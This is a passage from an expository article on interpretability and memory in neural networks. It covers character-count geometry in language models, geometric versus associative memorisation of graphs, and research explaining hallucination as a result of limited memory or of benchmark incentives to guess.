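$$\text{score}(c, w) = \cos\big(\omega\,(w - c - r)\big)$$

where $w$ is the width, $\omega$ is the angle per character, and $r$ is a fixed offset. The score peaks when $r$ characters remain, whatever the width. If the count and the width each lay on a straight line, the head could only multiply them, and the product would have no peak near the end of the line.

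In the residual stream, the directions for character count and line width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. One attention head's weights transform these directions so that their cosine similarity is almost 1 when the width is slightly larger than the count. A single head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, so the model uses several heads with different offsets. Their combined output traces a curve in a plane that captures 92% of the variance in the representation of characters remaining.

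Near its final layers, the model represents the number of characters remaining in the line and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that do not. On real text, this boundary ranks a place that needs a line break above one that does not in 91% of pairs.

When Gurnee and colleagues removed the count's dimensions from an early layer, the loss rose substantially only where the next token was a line break. In the "aluminum" prompt, they replaced the average vector for 42 characters with the average for other counts, and the model's decision changed accordingly, even when they changed only the six dimensions.

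Another test used "@@", a marker in records of code changes, because some of the heads that attend to the previous line break also respond to it. Inserting "@@" into the prompt without changing the line's length drew these heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the model's prediction of the next one. Most other character pairs had only a moderate effect. Together with the interventions, this is strong evidence that the model uses the curve.

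T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same curve in open models, using text wrapped at 150 characters. In six models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia families, three dimensions accounted for 94–98% of the variance between average vectors. In GPT-2 they accounted for 79%, and GPT-2 models were also poor at predicting line breaks. The largest GPT-2 got 20% of the breaks right, while a smaller Pythia model with 410 million parameters got 64%, so size was not the reason.

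T-Tech did not intervene on the models, so this evidence is weaker. The method used to find the main dimensions also tends to turn any smoothly changing series into waves, so a round shape alone is little evidence of how a model uses the count.

### A graph memorised edge by edge

Numbers have an order before training starts. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph whose nodes have arbitrary names, and a network has to work out how they are arranged from a list of edges.

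The main graphs consist of thousands of separate paths that all start at a shared root node. One has 10,000 paths of six nodes each, counting the root, for a total of about 50,000 nodes. The researchers trained a 12-layer transformer on every edge in both directions, as pairs of node names. For 75% of the paths, they also trained it to give the node next to the root when shown the node at the far end. They tested it on the remaining paths, which it had seen only as individual edges.

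Accuracy on unseen paths reached 100% in the best cases, while random guessing among 10,000 paths would be right 0.01% of the time. Mamba, a sequence model without attention, also succeeded. When a transformer instead received a new graph in its prompt each time, it did no better than chance, even with only two paths.

### Associative and geometric memory

The success is surprising if the network stores edges in an associative memory like the ones that researchers have built by formula. Noroozizadeh and colleagues describe such a memory by the score it gives to node $v$ after node $u$:

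$$f(u)[v] = \Phi(u)^\top W\,\Phi(v)$$

Here $W$ is the same sum of grids as in the hand-built memories, one for each edge. The embeddings $\Phi$, the vectors for the nodes, are random or perpendicular, so they contain no information about the graph. Only direct neighbours get a high score. To get from the end of a path to its start, the network would have to look up one neighbour after another, and it is not trained on the intermediate steps. A partly correct sequence of lookups does not lower the loss, so gradient descent has little to guide it.

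In a geometric memory, the simplest form of the score is

$$f(u)[v] = \Phi(u)\cdot\Phi(v)$$

and the embeddings are arranged so that the score reflects how close two nodes are over many steps. For a ring of 15 nodes, the embeddings could lie on a circle, 24 degrees apart:

| Steps apart | Associative: overlap of embeddings | Associative: score | Geometric: overlap and score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.91 |
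| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | −0.98 |

Both memories rank a node's two neighbours above all other nodes, so both have learned the edges. In the geometric memory, a node overlaps most with itself, which the network has to correct. But only the geometric embeddings show that two nodes are on opposite sides of the ring, which can't be read from any single edge.

In the large graphs, nodes on the same path have similar embeddings, so the network can find the start of a path in one step by choosing the root's neighbour whose embedding overlaps most with that of the given end node. This held for unseen paths too. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues froze the embeddings at random values, the network failed to learn the path task even after 50,000 passes through the data.

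### Explanations that do not settle it

The geometry also appeared in networks trained only on edges, so path questions were not needed to make a network organise its embeddings this way. These networks reached high accuracy on unseen paths after brief further training on path questions, but their accuracy soon fell.

Limited capacity does not explain the geometry either. On small graphs, the same networks could learn every edge with frozen embeddings and one trainable layer, a setup that allows only associative storage. The geometry still appeared with 512-dimensional embeddings for a handful of nodes, even without weight decay or dropout.

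Gradient descent can easily find a lookup table. It found one in two steps in wide networks with frozen embeddings, while the geometry took 100 steps or more. The comparison is not quite even, because the lookup experiment used frozen embeddings and a higher learning rate. The result also does not show that every network builds a lookup table before replacing it with a geometry.

The remaining possible explanation is that the geometry is a shorter code than a list of edges. Noroozizadeh and colleagues estimate that the list takes about $|E|\log_2|V|$ bits, where $|E|$ is the number of edges and $|V|$ the number of nodes. For $d$ paths of length $\ell$, geometric embeddings take roughly $|V|\log_2 d\,\log_2 \ell$ bits. With 10,000 paths of six nodes, the embeddings need about 1.7 million bits, while the list needs about 0.8 million if it stores each edge in one direction and 1.6 million if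 it stores both.

The graph could not be compressed much. Its names are random, so no code can describe such a graph in fewer than about 590,000 bits on average. In modular addition, the rule is shorter than the table, which might explain why the network learned it. In the graph task, the network learned an organised solution that was no shorter than the list, so a preference for short codes cannot be the only reason why networks develop organised representations.

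The geometry might still be simpler by other measures. Noroozizadeh and colleagues also compare the sizes of the weights and find that they differ by only a small factor. However, their total for the associative memory includes only the table $W$ and leaves out the embeddings that serve as its keys. Including the embeddings, which a network that trains both must also maintain, would about double the sum of squared weights in their example. They acknowledge that a finer measure, such as how sensitive the loss is to small changes in the weights, might explain the preference for the geometry.

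Whether a network's memory becomes geometric also depends on the training settings, so a general tendency towards geometry does not hold for every network. On the 15-node ring, a network that started with large random embeddings and a low learning rate learned a purely associative memory. The memory became geometric when the initial embeddings were 50 times smaller, and more weight decay or a higher learning rate also moved it towards geometry.

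### Slow waves on a graph

To see where the geometry comes from, Noroozizadeh and colleagues studied a simpler model based on Node2Vec, a method for turning the nodes of a graph into vectors. It has embeddings but no table $W$, and it scores two nodes by their dot product. If the rows of $V$ are the embeddings, each training step changes them by

$$\Delta V = \eta\, C V, \qquad C = (D^{-1}A - P) + (D^{-1}A - P)^\top$$

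Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $A$ records which nodes are neighbours, and $D$ holds the number of neighbours each node has. Dividing $A$ by these counts gives the correct probabilities for the next node, and $P$ holds the model's predictions.

An eigenvector of $C$ is a pattern of values over the nodes that $C$ only rescales, by a factor called its eigenvalue. On a ring, these patterns are waves. Suppose every node at first mostly predicts itself, so that $P$ is close to the identity matrix. On the 15-node ring, the slowest wave then has an eigenvalue of −0.17 and the fastest −3.96. With $\eta = 0.1$, one step shrinks the slowest wave by 1.7% and the fastest by 40%. As training continues, the eigenvalues for the slow waves rise towards zero, so they stop shrinking and remain in the embeddings. The slowest cosine and sine waves together place the nodes on a circle.

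This tendency to keep only a few patterns is called spectral bias. Slow patterns contain information about the whole graph because they change little from one node to the next. In these experiments, the bias appeared even when the embeddings had more dimensions than the graph had nodes. Earlier theories had usually assumed a bottleneck or some other explicit pressure.

The analysis is partly empirical. It does not solve the main puzzle of why a deeper network would learn the geometry rather than an ordinary associative memory, because the simpler model has no separate table in which to build such a memory. Transformers had less tidy geometries than the simpler model, possibly because they mix the two kinds of memory.

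### From graphs to facts in language models

In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to facts with different relations, such as a person's birthplace and occupation. They trained one-layer transformers on random facts about $N$ subjects, with $R$ relations each. The width needed grew in proportion to $\log N$ with trainable embeddings, but roughly in proportion to $N$ or $\sqrt N$ with frozen ones, depending on whether the MLP could widen too. For 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, 128 dimensions were enough with trainable embeddings, compared with 512 with frozen ones.

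In the trained networks, each subject's embedding was approximately a sum of vectors for all its answers, and the MLP selected the one that answered the question. Ravfogel and colleagues then froze the MLP and wrote new random facts into the embeddings. The MLP answered many questions about these facts without further training, so it had learned a general way of selecting answers.

The embedding table holds the facts, and the network has about as many parameters in total as an associative memory, so the limit on bits per parameter still applies. But the network needs much less computation to retrieve a fact, because it reads only one row of the table.

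Combining facts is harder. With ten relations, one subject has 1,000 possible three-step questions, such as who employs their spouse's mother. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that a network answering all such questions without writing out intermediate steps needs either very wide embeddings or very many other weights. If it can write out each step, it only has to look up one fact at a time. The path task avoids this problem because the network answers only one question about each end node, and nodes on the same path can share most of their embedding.

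In five pretrained language models, linear probes could often recover facts about a subject from the residual stream at the subject's last token. On Wikipedia facts that the models knew, the probes ranked the right answer first 53–55% of the time in three models, compared with 14–18% for always guessing the most common answer. The signal was strongest about three quarters of the way through the models and weaker in the token embeddings. This fits a geometric memory in a middle layer, but an associative memory would produce the same signal if earlier MLP layers had retrieved the facts and added them to the stream.

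Tests of large models give little sign that they can easily chain many memorised facts. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models questions that chained real facts, with reasoning switched off. Although the models knew every individual fact, they correctly answered only 37–64% of two-step questions from memory, and at most 12% of questions with four or more steps. With the facts in the prompt, they answered every two-step question correctly. In the path experiments, by contrast, the transformer succeeded when it had memorised the graph and failed when it was given a graph in its prompt.

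Detkov and colleagues' questions involve a different relation at each step, so knowing that two entities are close together is not enough to answer them. Their results therefore don't rule out geometric memory in large models, but they show that any such geometry doesn't make chains of ordinary facts easy to follow.

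## Why a full memory produces false facts

A language model without room for all the facts in its training text could store some of them and answer "I don't know" about the rest. In practice, models often state falsehoods with confidence, which researchers call hallucination. One explanation is that these falsehoods are a by-product of using a small memory efficiently. Another is that models guess about facts they have never seen, and developers reward them for guessing.

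### One bit for three answers

Rate-distortion theory, which Shannon founded, studies how accurately a memory can store items with fewer bits than exact storage needs. The rate is the number of bits per item, and the distortion is the average error. The theory finds the lowest rate that keeps the distortion within a given limit.

Suppose a memory has one bit to store the answers to three yes-or-no questions, and each answer is equally likely to be yes or no. It could store one answer and guess the other two, which gets two of the three right on average. Or it could store whichever answer is more common and use it for all three questions. That gets all three right a quarter of the time and two right otherwise, for an average of 2.25. The second method is more accurate overall, but none of its answers is certain to be right.

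### Telling facts from plausible claims

*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, by Anxin Guo and Jingwei Li, treats factual judgement as membership testing, or deciding whether an item belongs to a stored set. The set contains the facts, and every plausible claim outside it is false. The facts are random, so nothing about a claim reveals whether it is true. The model has seen every fact in training, so it would never be wrong if it could store them all.

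Since 1970, programmers have used Bloom filters as a compact way to test whether an item is in a stored set. The filter keeps a row of bits that all start at 0. To store an item, it uses fixed scrambling rules, called hash functions, to turn the item into several positions in the row, and sets the bits there to 1. To test an item, it checks whether all of that item's positions contain a 1. A stored item always passes, but an item that was never stored also passes if stored items happen to have set all of its positions.

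A thought experiment gives the smallest memory that such a tester needs. Imagine a long list of random rules, each of which accepts 1% of all claims. A rule accepts any particular fact with probability 1/100, and all $n$ facts with probability $1/100^n$. We would have to search about $100^n$ rules to find one that accepts every fact. Recording its place in the list takes $\log_2 100^n$ bits, or about 6.6 bits per fact, no matter how long the facts are. (A Bloom filter needs about 9.6.)

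Guo and Li generalise this using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two probability distributions:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log_2\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The KL divergence of $P$ from $Q$ is the average number of extra bits needed to encode outcomes from $P$ with a code designed for $Q$. In this case, $P$ is the distribution of the model's confidence scores for facts, and $Q$ is the distribution of its scores for false claims. Guo and Li proved that the number of bits needed per fact is the smallest KL divergence between any $P$ and $Q$ that keep the errors within the chosen limits. The result is exact in the limit as the fraction of plausible claims that are facts approaches zero.

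If the model accepts every fact and 1% of false claims, the sum has a single term, $1 \times \log_2(1/0.01) = 6.6$ bits. Other error rates give:

| Facts accepted | False claims accepted | Bits per fact |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 3.3 |
| 100% | 1% | 6.6 |
| 90% | 1% | 5.5 |
| 100% | 0.1% | 10.0 |
| 50% | none | no finite number |

A model needs far more memory to avoid accepting false claims than to avoid missing true ones. Even a model that recognises only half of the facts needs unlimited memory per fact to reject every false claim, because the number of false claims has no limit. If the number of claims is large but finite, the memory needed is finite but still high. For 10,000 valid ID numbers among 10 trillion possible ones, accepting all the valid numbers and no others takes about 31 bits per valid number. With only 6.6 bits per valid number, a model could recognise all the valid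 numbers if it may accept 1% of the false ones, but only about 22% if it must reject every false one.

### Why the errors come with confidence

Guo and Li show that the usual training loss discourages a model from responding to a shortage of memory by becoming less confident. If a model assigns confidence $x$ to a claim, the loss is $-\log_2 x$ bits when the claim is true and $-\log_2(1-x)$ when it is false. They prove that, for a given amount of memory, the loss is lowest only when all facts get the same high confidence, a fraction $q$ of false claims get that same confidence, and all other false claims get zero. This takes $\log_2(1/q)$ bits of memory per fact.

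With 6.6 bits of memory for each of the 10,000 ID numbers and equal numbers of true and false examples in training, the best model gives 99% confidence to every valid number and to 1% of the false ones. Its average loss is 0.04 bits per example. A cautious model could use the same memory to recognise 22% of the valid numbers with certainty and give every other number the same confidence, ideally 44%. Its average loss would be 0.88 bits per example, over twenty times as high.

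In this arrangement, no false claim gets an intermediate score. If only false claims receive a certain score, that score can be lowered to zero, which reduces the loss without using more memory. Raising the threshold for accepting a claim therefore doesn't help, because any threshold that excludes the remaining false claims also excludes all the facts.

The 99% confidence is accurate for the training examples, where valid numbers are as common as false ones. But the model also accepts 1% of the 10 trillion false numbers. That is 100 billion, or ten million for every valid number. If it were tested on numbers picked at random, almost every number it accepted would be false.

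### Random strings and real book numbers

Guo and Li first tested the theory on two-layer transformers trained from scratch to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. The models had between 8,767 and 33,085 parameters. Most false strings scored low, but some scored as high as the real ones. The KL divergence between the two sets of scores was only about 12% above the minimum for the losses the models reached.

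These models stored nearly 2 bits per parameter, about as much as in the biography experiments. At that rate, a model with one parameter per string should accept about a quarter of all false strings. Giving the real strings more weight in training made the models recognise them more reliably but also accept far more false strings. When the real strings had little weight, the scores for both real and false strings spread out, which the theory does not predict.

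The second test used LoRA adapters on Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained model with 2 billion parameters. The model learned to recognise 10,000 random 13-digit numbers in some runs and 10,000 real ISBNs (book identifiers) in others. The false ISBNs had realistic publisher prefixes, so the model couldn't use implausible prefixes to reject them. Across twelve runs, the KL divergence was 14–22% above the minimum, with no clear difference between ISBNs and random numbers. Pretraining made learning faster but did not noticeably improve the trade-off between memory and errors.

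In all of these tests, researchers trained the model to judge membership and labelled the false examples as false. Ordinary pretraining text has no such labels, so the experiments are good evidence about how a network judges facts when its memory is limited, but only indirect evidence about why a chatbot makes up a book.

### Seen but stored too coarsely

Many factual questions ask for one of several answers instead of a yes or no. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, study $N$ questions that each have one of $K$ answers, chosen at random. A model sees the answers to $M$ of the questions and can store $B$ bits about them. The share of the questions that it has seen is $s = M/N$, and it has $r = B/M$ bits for each of them. Its error rate $\mathcal{E}$ over all the questions satisfies

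$$\mathcal{E} \;\geq\; s\,\delta^\star(r) + (1-s)\,\frac{K-1}{K}$$

The second term is the error from guessing on questions the model has never seen, which the authors call missing coverage. The first is the error on facts that it has seen but stored too coarsely. Here $\delta^\star(r)$ is the lowest possible error rate with $r$ bits per fact. It is the value of $D$ that solves

$$r = \log_2 K - h(D) - D\log_2(K-1)$$

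where $h(D)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability $D$. The two subtracted terms are the bits saved by not recording which answers are wrong and what the right ones are.

With ten possible answers, storing one exactly takes 3.32 bits, so 160 bits can hold about 48. If a model sees more facts than that and spreads the 160 bits over all of them, the lowest possible error rates for $N = 5{,}000$ are:

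| Facts seen | Bits per fact | Error on seen facts | Error on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.2 | 1% | 89.1% |
| 500 | 0.32 | 65% | 87.5% |
| 2,000 | 0.08 | 79% | 85.5% |
| 5,000 | 0.032 | 83% | 83.1% |

As the model sees more facts, it recalls each one less accurately, but its overall accuracy improves. Storing 48 answers exactly gives about 43 more correct answers than guessing all 5,000, while spreading the same bits across all of them gives about 345 more. As with the single bit for three answers, the memory that gets the most answers right is unreliable on each individual answer.

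A model that stored only 48 answers could say "I don't know" to everything else, but only if it also stored a record of which 48 of the 5,000 questions it could answer. That record takes about 387 bits, more than twice as many as the answers themselves, and the bound doesn't include them. An approximate record would take fewer bits, but it would be a membership tester like those that Guo and Li study, and would sometimes classify an unknown question as known.

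A memory has less to store when one fact determines the answers to several questions. Someone's birth year, for example, also determines their age at every later event. If each stored fact answers ten questions, 250 facts cover 2,500 of the 5,000 questions. With 160 bits, the lowest possible error over all questions is then 71.6%, compared with 88.2% if each fact answers only one. But when a stored fact is wrong, all ten answers are wrong, and they may look convincing because they agree with one another.

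### Adding facts to Qwen3

Wang and colleagues tested the theory by training LoRA adapters on made-up names, each paired with a random digit. A higher adapter rank means more trainable parameters. The table gives Qwen3-8B's error rates on the names it had trained on. Guessing would be wrong 90% of the time.

| Adapter rank | 512 facts | 2,048 | 8,192 | 28,672 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5% | 12% | 70% | 88% |
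| 16 | 3% | 5% | 38% | 86% |
| 64 | 2% | 3% | 11% | 71% |

At rank 16, the larger Qwen3-32B did somewhat better, with a 29% error rate on 8,192 facts, while the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B did somewhat worse, at 43%. Structure helped as predicted, with the error rate on 8,192 questions falling from 45% when every answer was independent to 9% when ten questions shared each underlying fact. A version of Qwen-32B trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model got 33% of 8,192 facts wrong when asked directly and 57% wrong when the questions were reworded. Its error rate on names it had never seen stayed near 90%.

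These results show that a model can lose facts it has seen as their number grows, but they don't show that the adapters were full. Storing 28,672 random digits takes about 95,000 bits. A rank-4 adapter of this kind on Qwen3-8B has about 3 million parameters, so it would need to store only 0.03 bits per parameter, while Guo and Li's rank-4 adapters stored 0.17. Short training is a likely cause of many of the errors. Wang and colleagues trained on each fact only about 20 times, while Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed 100 exposures to store 1 bit per parameter. The bound still applies, because it depends on how much information the model has stored, whatever kept it from storing more.

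### Guessing about facts never seen

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain hallucination without assuming any shortage of memory. They ask how well a model's own probabilities separate valid statements from plausible errors. To turn a language model into a classifier, they count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of plausible errors. If this classifier is wrong at a rate $e$ on an equal mix of valid statements and errors, the model generates errors at a rate of at least

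$$2e - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

The middle term is small when plausible errors far outnumber the valid statements $\mathcal{V}$. The last term measures miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and how often they actually occur. Pretraining tends to make this gap small, because if it were large, rescaling the probabilities would lower the loss.

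For random facts such as birthdays, this means that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Based on an idea of Alan Turing's, the share that appear once estimates how often a question will concern someone whose birthday the model has never seen. The model's errors therefore aren't necessarily on the birthdays that appear once. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had proved an earlier version of the result, which didn't include questions or the option of answering "I don't know".

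Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right raised the expected score. They suggest including the penalty for errors in the question. If a wrong answer loses three points and a right one gains one, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% sure.

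Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested this on 4,326 factual questions. They had four leading models answer each question twice and decline if the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors in all four but also reduced accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro. When they told the models that declining would earn half a point, under a scoring rule equivalent to a one-point penalty for errors, the same check raised Gemini's score from 0.46 to 0.55. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected a method that made the model more reliable.

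The two accounts explain different errors. If a birthday appears only in an obituary outside the training data, the model never saw it, and more memory would not help. Made-up references to books and articles are harder to explain by missing coverage, because most publications are mentioned many times. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that models have often made up references anyway, and suggest that neural networks are a poor way to store them. A shortage of memory might be one reason for this, and the ISBN tests come close to this case. Neither account is needed to explain why a model miscounts the letters in a word, since it receives tokens instead of letters.

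### Rules use memory too

In a later paper, *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) add rules to the random-fact model. They divide the information a network holds about its training data into three parts: general rules, separate facts that no rule predicts, and a record of which examples were in the training set. All three take up the same limited memory. A network can therefore learn the rules well and perform as well on new examples as on its training examples, yet still have too little memory left to distinguish facts from falsehoods.

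The experiment tested small transformers on invented relationships, with rules such as "your father's mother is your grandmother". Each model's threshold was set just low enough to accept every true statement, and the false statements it also accepted were counted. With the number of facts fixed, more rules led to more false acceptances, and larger models were less affected. This fits the theory, but the threshold depends on the true statement with the lowest score. One badly learned rule could therefore lower the threshold for every statement, even if the separate facts had lost no memory. The experiment did not measure the three parts directly.

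Rules can save memory, as in modular addition, but a rule that covers only a few facts may take more bits to store than it saves.

### What retrieval and abstention can fix

Retrieval, in which a model looks facts up in a database or on the web, can deal with both missing coverage and coarse storage, because the facts no longer have to fit in the weights. It can't help if no source contains the answer, which is why OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that accuracy will never reach 100%. It may also fail if the model searches only when it is unsure, because a false claim that scores as high as a fact would not trigger a search.

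Abstention works best when a model can tell that it is guessing. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for pretrained models, since a system could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and decline everything else. Such a system is possible under Guo and Li's theory, but it has to recognise exactly which questions are on the list.

With less memory, a model has to give up some facts to avoid falsehoods. Xu and colleagues proved that if a model stores $R$ bits per fact and accepts a share $\alpha$ of the facts, the share $\beta$ of false claims that it accepts is at least

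$$\beta \geq 2^{-(R + h(\alpha))/\alpha}$$

With 6.6 bits per fact, a model that accepts every fact must also accept at least 1% of false claims. A model that accepts only half the facts could reduce this to about 1 in 40,000, but only if its training had arranged the scores for that purpose. A threshold added after training cannot separate claims that have the same score.

Asking a model the same question twice can sometimes detect false facts better than checking its confidence. Suppose it accepts a person's true birthday and 1% of the 364 wrong dates, or three to four on average, all with equal confidence. Each date looks reliable on its own, but two separate answers will often differ. Since a person has only one birthday, at least one of those answers must be wrong. The random-fact model leaves out this constraint.

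### How random is real knowledge?

The birthday example also shows that the best way to store a fact depends on the question. If a model used a membership tester with 6.6 bits per person and picked one of the accepted dates at random, it would be right only about 27% of the time. A code designed to recall the date could be right about 85% of the time with the same number of bits, and 8.5 bits per person would store every date exactly. Avoiding falsehoods therefore takes much more memory mainly when a question has a vast number of plausible answers, such as whether a particular book, court case or person exists. Wang and colleagues' bound is a better guide when the question narrows the answer to a short list.

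Much of what people ask about is less random than either model assumes. A language model can infer a likely nationality from a name or a likely decade from a book's subject, which reduces the bits it needs. These inferences can also make false answers harder to spot, because they follow the usual patterns. As in the biography experiments, rare facts are the most at risk. Guo and Li cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues with 400,000 invented profiles, in which a model with 7.2 million parameters was wrong about almost all the people who appeared only four times. It wrote fluent profiles with false details rather than declining to answer.
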